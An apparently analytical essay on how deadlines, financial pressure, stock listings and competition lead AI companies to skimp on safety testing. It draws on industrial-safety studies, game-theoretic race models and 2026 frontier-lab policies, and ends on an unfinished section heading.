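Firms also neglect prevention when it would make their own work faster, so bonuses can't be the whole explanation. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors and oil. They attribute this neglect to timing. A firm that stops maintaining its machines or training its staff frees hours for production immediately, but the machines and skills take months or years to deteriorate.

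A hypothetical team works 40 hours a week, 30 on production and 10 on prevention, and produces 30 units a week. If it spends all 40 hours on production, it produces 40 units a week at first, but without prevention its output per hour then falls by 10% each month.

| Month | Weekly output with prevention | Weekly output without prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 32.4 |
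| 4 | 30 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 30 | 26.2 |
| 6 | 30 | 23.6 |
| 7 | 30 | 21.3 |

From the fourth month, the team produces less than it used to. But its total output since the change stays above what the old pace would have produced until the seventh month. A manager who leaves for a better job after six months therefore has a good record, and the successor takes over a less productive team. The successor also has less time for prevention, because the team is now behind on its targets.

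Repenning and Sterman argue that managers often miss this and keep applying pressure, because experience seems to show them that it works. In their example, managers press each employee for six more hours of productive work a week. The employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by quietly skipping training and maintenance. Managers see output rise by six hours' worth and conclude that their staff had been slacking. They overestimate the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three, and when output later falls, they apply more pressure.

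Staff then have a reason to hide problems. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because each hid known faults and hoped somebody else would have to admit to one first. Firms also promoted people who rescued projects in trouble, and one project leader said he owed his career to such rescues. The article's title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

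In 1991, the chemicals company DuPont found that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran for 10% to 15% less of the time. It built a game in which staff could run a plant for simulated years and see what happened when they cut maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not.

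BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which managers had learned from the game to expect. The refinery later estimated the gains at $43 million a year, for a yearly cost of $320,000. One team stopped butane waste that had cost $1.5 million a year. The repair took two weeks and $5,000, and team members had known how to do it for eight years.

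These are success stories from plants that were not chosen at random. Managers who volunteer for such a programme may be better managers anyway, and the threat of closure gave Lima's staff another reason to work hard. The cases are better evidence that a firm can leave a very profitable repair undone for years, even when its staff know about it.

An AI company could fall into the same trap if it fixed each way of bypassing a model's safeguards as users reported it, but never found time to strengthen the safeguards themselves. However, a refinery bears the losses from its own breakdowns. If an AI company's failures mostly hurt other people, neglect may never reduce the company's own output, so it could keep cutting prevention without being in a trap.

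### Financial pressure and injuries

Accidents at work provide some of the best evidence on whether financial pressure makes firms less careful, because employers have to record them. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at 868 American firms with their profits relative to stock-market analysts' forecasts. According to OHS Insider, a trade publication, about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness at firms that met or only just beat the forecast, compared with about one in 27 at the others. After the study controlled for other differences, the rate at firms that met or only just beat the forecast was still 5% to 15% higher.

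Firms that only just met their forecasts had more injuries than firms that missed them, which suggests that managers close to the target did something risky to reach it. If bad management or a lack of money alone explained the injuries, the firms that missed should have had the most. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) links the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to cuts in spending that managers could easily postpone, which may include training and supervision.

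The link was weaker where injuries cost the firm more or where someone could draw attention to them: in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised insurance premiums more, and at firms with many government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. This is encouraging because it suggests that firms under pressure still respond to what an accident would cost them. It is also a reason to expect them to take less care over harms that cost them nothing.

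Debt seems to have a similar effect. Using data from 2002 to 2009, Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets (a fairly large but not unusual rise), its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5%. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared in comparisons of each workplace only with itself over time, so cash may not have been the cause.

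They therefore looked at three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday for profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. Firms generally became safer when they gained money and more dangerous when they lost it. A one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow reduced injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. A hidden cause could explain any one of these results, but to explain all three it would have to produce the same pattern among largely different firms.

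The same study found that a one-standard-deviation higher injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower market value. If injuries cause this loss, which the study can't prove, firms short of money may be cutting safety spending that would have paid for itself. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety also worsened when firms broke the terms of their loans and lenders pressed them to cut costs.

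Anthropic's cash reserves show that a leading AI company need not be short of money. For such a company, *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), a study of American metal mines, may be a better guide. It found that injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially when metal prices went up. Higher prices gave mines more money to spend on safety, but they also made lost production more expensive, and the second effect was stronger. Injuries fell when a mine received extra cash without a change in the value of its output.

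AI developers are in a boom too, and a week's delay for testing costs more in lost sales when sales are high. Giving a rich developer more money for safety might therefore achieve little if its managers are short of time rather than money.

### What a stock-market listing may change

Anthropic is already listed, and OpenAI filed for a listing in June, according to the Hindustan Times article *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. In September, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies were under pressure to keep producing better models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars.

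The most worrying comparison is with American coal mines. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) examines what happened when a listed company bought a mine or the mine's owner went public. Coal output per hour rose by 13.2%, worth about $3.2 million a year to the average mine. Safety violations also rose, mainly because violations of rules meant to prevent unlikely accidents increased by nearly 57%. Deaths increased about fourfold relative to the sample's average, but this figure is probably less reliable because deaths are rare.

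The mines took more risks, but only those that would probably have no consequences for them. The mines with the largest gains in productivity also had the largest increases in violations. An AI company that behaved the same way would keep fixing the faults that customers complain about, but spend less time testing for disasters that have never happened.

Gilje and Wittry found that being listed affected safety only in years when coal prices were falling. Shareholders then couldn't tell whether poor results came from the market or from bad managers, so managers had a strong reason to show better figures. In the metal mines, high prices were the danger, but both findings can be right because Charles and colleagues measured how prices affected mines in general, while Gilje and Wittry measured the additional effect of being listed. If the same holds for AI firms, being listed may affect safety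 most when the boom ends.

Listed companies could have bought mines that were already about to expand, so the coal study can't fully isolate the effect of a listing. But evidence from companies that left the stock market supports the same conclusion. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell, and stayed lower, after private-equity firms bought listed companies and took them private. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%. The paper's 2018 draft found no such fall at companies that were already private before the buyout, which suggests that relief from short-term market pressure was part of the reason.

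A listing also brings scrutiny. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. Analysts may make firms safer overall and still create a dangerous incentive in the few weeks when profits are close to the forecast. Inspectors can also offset some of the pressure. When the government moved a mine-inspection office much further away, violations rose at listed mines but not at private ones.

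It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. An analyst can read a mine's injury record, but nobody publishes an equivalent record of near misses at AI companies. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, so a stock market listing doesn't rule out an expensive safety decision. The company has hardly had time to miss a forecast, though, and a better test will be whether it still delays training when doing so would make it miss one.

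### Staff who raise problems

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. These employees said their companies prioritised product launches and rewarded progress on numerical targets, which didn't suit ethics work. They also said that frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on, and that because they lacked formal power, they had to persuade product teams one at a time.

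As a result, people who raised a problem took a personal risk, and Ali and colleagues found that this risk was greatest for those from marginalised backgrounds. The company may benefit from the warning, but the employee who gives it can lose allies, a good appraisal or their job. If the company responds by cancelling a feature, nobody will know whether the warning was right.

Interviews can't show how common this is, and people who feel ignored may be keener to talk. Most of the work also concerned ethics in ordinary products, not the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. But reorganisation has affected frontier safety staff too. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and disbanded the Mission Alignment team, its apparent successor, in February 2026.

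The way a company describes its goals may affect how staff receive a warning. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation* describes four experiments that Sam Kirshner and Jessica Lawson ran with more than 400 people. Participants imagined working for a digital-marketing firm and had to choose between an AI system's performance and qualities such as fairness. Some read that the firm was striving to become a leader and one of the largest in its field, while others read that it wanted to maintain its good standing.

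People with the ambitious goal were more willing to compromise on ethics. They also rated it less important for the firm's AI to avoid unfair discrimination, so the goal's wording seemed to affect their values as well as their choices. Kirshner and Lawson suggest that people feel a conflict when taking an ethical risk if they have been told to prevent losses, but not if they have been told to win.

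The experiments are weak evidence about how large the effect would be at an AI company, because participants lose nothing by delaying an imaginary product and read only one paragraph about a made-up firm, whereas employees may spend years at a real one. They do suggest that a company could do harm unintentionally, merely by talking constantly about winning. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's researchers were euphoric in September about an internal model's solution to a famous mathematical problem, which they had given it after hearing rumours that Anthropic had solved it first.

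### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from launch to launch and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*).

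He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and improving the safeguards as problems appear. CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează* reports his argument that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one mistake can't cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

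Robinson thought the debate should go deeper than particular rules or new laws, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. This resembles the repair trap, in which people are too busy with the next deadline to change how they work.

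OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He said it was also strengthening security in its research environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, so the claim about holding models back was true. But a company can stop one model that fails its tests and still rush all the others, which was closer to Robinson's complaint.

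There is a serious case for iterative deployment, because some faults appear only when millions of people use a system, and a company that finds them while its models are weak can fix them cheaply. Robinson's objection gets stronger as models become more powerful, because a company can learn only from mistakes small enough to recover from. AI companies can learn about backup systems and careful planning from aviation and nuclear power, but those industries learned much of what they know from fatal accidents, and they understand their machines far better than AI companies understand theirs. Robinson himself called for new science on how to control AI systems that act on their own.

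凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the public response. One admirer praised Robinson for treating safety as a subject with an existing literature and established methods. Critics wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That would be useful to know, but it isn't obvious which way shares would bias Robinson, since if he still held them he would lose money by damaging the company.

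Robinson was well placed to see how launches were run, but he is one witness, and others at OpenAI may have seen more care than he did. A record of which tests the company planned for each of those 12 launches, and which it finished, would make his account easier to judge.

### Signs inside a company

Most of the failures in this section leave traces in ordinary records, such as calendars, budgets and promotions, but each trace can also have an innocent explanation.

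| Failure | Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets credit for prevention | Staff win promotion for launches and rescues, and hardly ever for finding faults early | Few people in the sample worked on prevention |
| Rewards for speed crowd out testing | Tests get shorter as a launch approaches | The testers finished early |
| The firm is stuck in repair work | The same kinds of fault return, while planned preventive work keeps slipping | Usage has grown faster than the number of faults |
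| Financial targets squeeze safety | Safety spending or test time drops when profits are close to a forecast | The work was due to end then anyway |
| Safety staff lack power | They have objected to several launches, and none was changed or postponed | The objections turned out to be mistaken |
| Speaking up is risky | People who objected leave or miss promotion more often than similar colleagues | The numbers are too small to tell |
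| Goals favour winning | Launch reviews estimate the cost of a delay but not the cost of a failure | Another meeting considers failures |

Formal authority is worth checking separately from past objections, because someone with the right to stop a launch may never dare to use it, while others may persuade the chief executive without having it. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so an observer would want to know how often they have done so and whether the group has started to avoid recommendations it expects them to reject.

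Testing time before a launch is probably the easiest sign to measure. Suppose engineers deliver a model ten days late to testers who were due to have it for 28 days. The testers keep all 28 days if the company delays the launch by ten days, but lose eight if it delays the launch by only two. One such case may have a good explanation, but a company that absorbs most of the delay by cutting testing time in launch after launch is putting its launch dates ahead of testing.

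The same dates may show that the cause lies outside the company. If testers lose time mainly when a competitor is about to release a model, managers might still believe they can't postpone a launch, even with new bonuses and a stronger safety team.

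## Working out how rivals change the decision

Managers who cut testing because a competitor is about to launch may be making a sensible decision for their company. A safety practice can pay for itself if every developer adopts it and still lose money for a developer that adopts it alone.

### Two developers and four weeks of testing

Suppose a developer and its rival are about to release similar models, and each must decide whether to wait four weeks for outside testing. The invented figures below show each company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with what it would earn if neither waited. The developer's figure comes first and its rival's second.

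| | Rival waits | Rival launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | +20, +20 | −50, +60 |
| **Developer launches at once** | +60, −50 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, and both gain because tested models cause fewer accidents and businesses trust them more. If only one waits, some of its customers sign up with the other.

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns more by launching at once. It gets $60 million instead of $20 million if the rival waits, and it avoids a $50 million loss if the rival launches at once. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch at once and miss the $20 million each would have earned if both had waited. An adviser who studied the whole industry would therefore correctly conclude that testing pays, even though each company's finance department would correctly conclude that testing loses it money.

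Economists call this a collective action problem. Here it leads to racing, in which firms develop faster than they would choose to together, because each gains from arriving first. Under a common rule, which limits every competing firm at once, no company would wait alone. The developer would then compare $20 million with nothing and gladly accept the rule.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, studied what might get companies out of this trap. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their analysis, a company that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p should cooperate too if

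p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Here *a* is the company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it takes advantage of a rival that cooperates, and *d* if neither cooperates. With the figures above, no amount of trust is enough to make a developer cooperate, because even one that was certain its rival would wait would prefer the $60 million from taking advantage of that rival to the $20 million from cooperating.

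Now suppose that many large customers refuse to buy untested models, so that launching first gains the developer only $5 million. It should then wait if it is more than 77% sure that its rival will wait too. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The table gives an example of each and shows how that example would change this revised case.

| Condition | Example | Change in the developer's payoff ($ million) | Confidence in the rival it needs |
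|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The same outside evaluators confirm that both companies are testing | None, but the developer becomes more confident | 77% |
| Shared upside | Businesses buy more AI agents once all the leading models are tested | Both wait: from 20 to 30 | 67% |
| Low exposure | Most customers have yearly contracts and can't leave during a short delay | Waits alone: from −50 to −20 | 57% |
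| Low advantage | Even more customers refuse untested models | Launches alone: from 5 to 0 | 71% |
| Shared downside | An accident at either company would bring harsh rules for both | Neither waits: from 0 to −20 | 67% |

These conditions reinforce one another. If a developer knows that its rival has little to gain from launching first, it can be more confident that the rival will wait.

Looking at a single decision also makes the problem seem harder than it is. The same companies release models repeatedly, so one that breaks a promise to wait can expect its rival to stop waiting next time. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies may disagree about what counts as cooperating. If a rival gives testers four weeks with an early version and then changes the model, the developer has to decide whether that breaks the promise.

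They also asked why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a lot from reaching the market early. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. If so, competition reduces safety mainly where firms don't pay for the harm they cause.

### How a close rival reduces caution

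The payoff table leaves out how far apart the companies are in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes this gap in one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety makes it slower. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

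Let Δ be the leader's lead, measured as the amount of safety it could afford before a rival that took no precautions drew level. Let e be the enmity between the teams. At 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

The team in second place can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of winning without a disaster. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds safely with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). It therefore prefers to overtake whenever s is greater than Δ / e, and the leader can't raise s above that level without losing the lead.

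With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts it to 40%. This suggests that a company's dislike of a particular competitor, which does not appear in its accounts, can affect how long it tests its models.

### More firms, and more money

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

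Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda explaining that a firm that left the race would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on this same critical number of firms. The extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but make it more dangerous when there are many. A plausible reason for the difference is that a firm takes more care over something it expects to profit from. Taxing or rationing developers' resources could therefore backfire in a market with only two or three developers.

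### When profit-seeking firms would pause

Unlike firms in these models, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) can watch each other and adjust their speed at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Only if the more capable firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle could a disaster permanently end both firms' profits.

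Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety knowledge. Let k be the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race, g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, and h the constant yearly risk of disaster that would be as bad for them as the risk they face by racing. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if

h > (1 − g) × k.

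If racing raised profits by 10% a year and safety advanced at half its full speed, pacing would be better for both firms once the risk exceeded 5% a year. A 5% annual risk is alarmingly high for everyone else, but these firms care only about profits.

Two firms may race even when both would gain from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the danger is low, and that racing isn't a stable outcome when the danger is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Two pairs of firms with the same costs and risks could then behave differently, because each firm does what it expects its rival to do. When firms pace, the one behind goes at full speed, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond safety knowledge and waits for either that knowledge or its rival to catch up.

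Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide a new model for months before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. The conclusions differ because a team in a single contest can use that knowledge only to judge how much caution to give up to stay ahead of a close rival, while firms in a long contest can also use it to catch and punish cheating. The long contest describes frontier AI better, because companies release several models a year, but an announcement that a rival has nearly caught up could still frighten a company into cutting its next round of tests.

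### A catastrophe that deters nobody

One might expect a large enough danger to stop any race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, argues that it may not. Two players can each deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D each player's loss in a catastrophe, and I the leader's cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

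- for the leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player subtracts one from the other to decide whether to lead, leaving πV − I.

For example, suppose V is $1 trillion, I is $100 billion, and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. If a catastrophe would cost each player $5 trillion, the leader expects to lose $300 billion and the follower $1 trillion, so leading is $700 billion better. If the catastrophe would cost each player $50 trillion, both expect to lose far more, but leading is still $700 billion better. The range in which players deploy despite expecting a loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region", grows with the size of the catastrophe.

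The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that holding back does nothing to reduce the danger. Suppose that when one player waits, the other feels less hurried and does enough extra testing to raise the chance of safety from 80% to 90%. With a $50 trillion catastrophe, the follower now expects to lose $5 trillion and the leader $9.3 trillion, so waiting is much better. The size of the catastrophe matters again once one player's restraint changes what the other does.

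Tan's players are also "sovereign agents", which fits countries better than companies. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Fear of a catastrophe can even speed a company up. If it believes that its own AGI would have an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, the risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe adds $250 billion to the expected benefit of getting there first. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified competing partly by claiming superior care or values, Tan notes, but they can't all be right about being the safest.

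### Gan's estimate of what drives the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of the race comes from the commercial prize. It models the "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. Faster labs are more likely to win the prize, but they leave less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one lab ruins all of them.

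In his best-known comparison, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months. A common rule would extend it to 69 months, though only this second figure is a result.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Three labs, 18 months at full speed, 75% chance of catastrophe | A scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Half of compute spent on capability research and 5% on safety | Assumed |
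| The prize makes up half of what the industry stands to gain | Assumed |
| How much a head start improves a lab's chance of the prize | Chosen so that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research |
| 69 months and a 6% chance of catastrophe under a common rule | Calculated |

The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for racing at this speed to make sense, but it can't show that labs will do so.

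Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce danger for a lab to accept the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, so when the risk is small, a reduction of 1% lowers it by roughly one percentage point. Labs under a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, which makes up for receiving their money later. If labs chose separately but speed did not affect the prize, each would demand 0.75%, because it would count only a third of the danger it creates. Racing labs demand about 8.3%, and the extra 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

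Dividing the resulting risk between the two causes is harder, because each makes the other worse. Gan removes the causes one at a time.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Labs race | 75% |
| Labs count all the danger from their own research, but still compete for the prize | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects the prize, but each lab counts a third of the danger | 12% |
| Common rule | 6% |

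Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only the last 39% if the labs already count all of their own danger, averaging 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%, so the prize accounts for most of the gap only if the initial danger is very high.

The common rule nearly stops capability research, cutting it from 50% of compute to 0.06%. If a rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best one would set capability research at 7.7% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

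### What one lab gains or loses by slowing down

Gan finds that if one lab adopts the 0.06% share alone, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point fall is only 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, but it would still be an enormous benefit if the figures are right.

But according to Gan's formulas, it cuts the lab's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1%. The same formulas give each lab's expected payoff in four situations, where 1 is the value a lab would keep if it survived the period without winning the prize.

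| Situation | The lab that acts alone | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One slows down and the others race | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All three follow the common rule | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One breaks the common rule and races at 50% | 2.2 | 0.5 |

These payoffs have the same structure as the example with two developers. A lab triples its payoff if all the labs slow down together and loses about a fifth of it if it slows down alone, but it gets the highest payoff by cheating while the others slow down. A voluntary promise to slow down would therefore be hard to keep. When one lab slows down alone, most of the benefit goes to its rivals, whose payoffs double.

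In Gan's model, more labs make the race faster. Two labs would spend 11% of compute on capability research, three would spend 50%, and four would spend the maximum of 95%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more labs make the race faster, though each lab in Gan's model brings its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed amount.

More surprisingly, labs would slow to the common rule's pace if each published all its capability findings immediately, because hurrying would not put any of them ahead. But companies publish late and keep much secret, and one that expected to lead would have no reason to change that.

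In Gan's model, labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, and each picks one speed and keeps it. The calibration also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because no contest for the prize would then lead labs to choose 50% speed. His percentages are best read as consequences of one frightening scenario. The order of the four payoffs is more useful for diagnosing a company, because it explains how managers could honestly want a slower race and still refuse to slow their own company.

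### People playing at a race

Almost nobody has tested these ideas on real decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

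Neither of the researchers' predictions held. They had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and cautious people to play more safely than others. They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that people tended to copy their opponents. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds that the player would choose unsafely in the next round by about 1.8.

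The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safely, being ahead made a player less likely to take risks, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. When a player had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead seemed, if anything, to make that player more likely to take risks. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

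The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Still, the experiment suggests that managers may respond more to what a rival has just done than to how dangerous their product is.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have written this response into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says more loosely that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether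 others adopt similar ones.

Anthropic had a similar clause in October 2024. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would say so openly and press the US government to regulate.

The argument that a second unsafe model adds little risk resembles Tan's cancellation and has the same weakness. The second model gives thieves another target and criminals another tool, and it can fail in ways the first doesn't. In Gan's model, every lab's research adds to the danger.

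In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had followed since 2023. Earlier versions committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the most demanding safeguards are in the second group. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promised to consider delaying a dangerous model if it had a clear lead. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

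A pledge to delay only when ahead resembles what the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But firms in the model also pause when they are level, at least if they have not gone too far beyond what safety knowledge can handle. Leading American developers are usually so close together that a pledge that binds only a clear leader may never apply.

Clauses like these can support cooperation or undermine it. A developer that promises to keep its safeguards as long as its rivals keep theirs gives those rivals a reason to do so, much as the threat of a price war can stop a shop from cutting prices. For this to work, rivals must be able to see whether the developer has kept its promise, and the developer must specify what would trigger a change. OpenAI's clause comes closer to this than Google DeepMind's, which doesn't specify how many others must adopt which measures. If the trigger is vague,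 any company can point to a competitor that is doing less, and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for everyone.

Companies also don't always act as their written policies suggest. Anthropic went ahead with its November delay without waiting for any rival to do the same, although its policy no longer required it to stop alone.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of controls:

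1. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, including unintended hacking, during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

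This could help solve the problem of trust, because a developer that knows an auditor is checking its rival's safeguards has more reason to keep its own. But Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish what the auditors find, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. If one company hires a strict auditor and another hires a lenient one, neither learns much from hearing that both passed.

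The accord also has no penalties. The signatories wrote that they were "committed to doing this" and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation that still left questions unanswered.

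Self-regulation has a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, one run by the chemical industry and one by operators of nuclear power plants. The nuclear scheme is generally thought to have worked better, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. The accord looks more like the chemical industry's scheme.

The accord also does not bind every company. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese developers signed either. A signatory that loses customers to a company outside the accord has the same reason to cut corners on safety as it had before signing.

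Most importantly, the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the labs in his model, since each would still gain as much from speeding up. It might make them safer in other ways. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would trade some of the extra safety for speed, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute.

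### Reasons to doubt that rivals force a firm's hand

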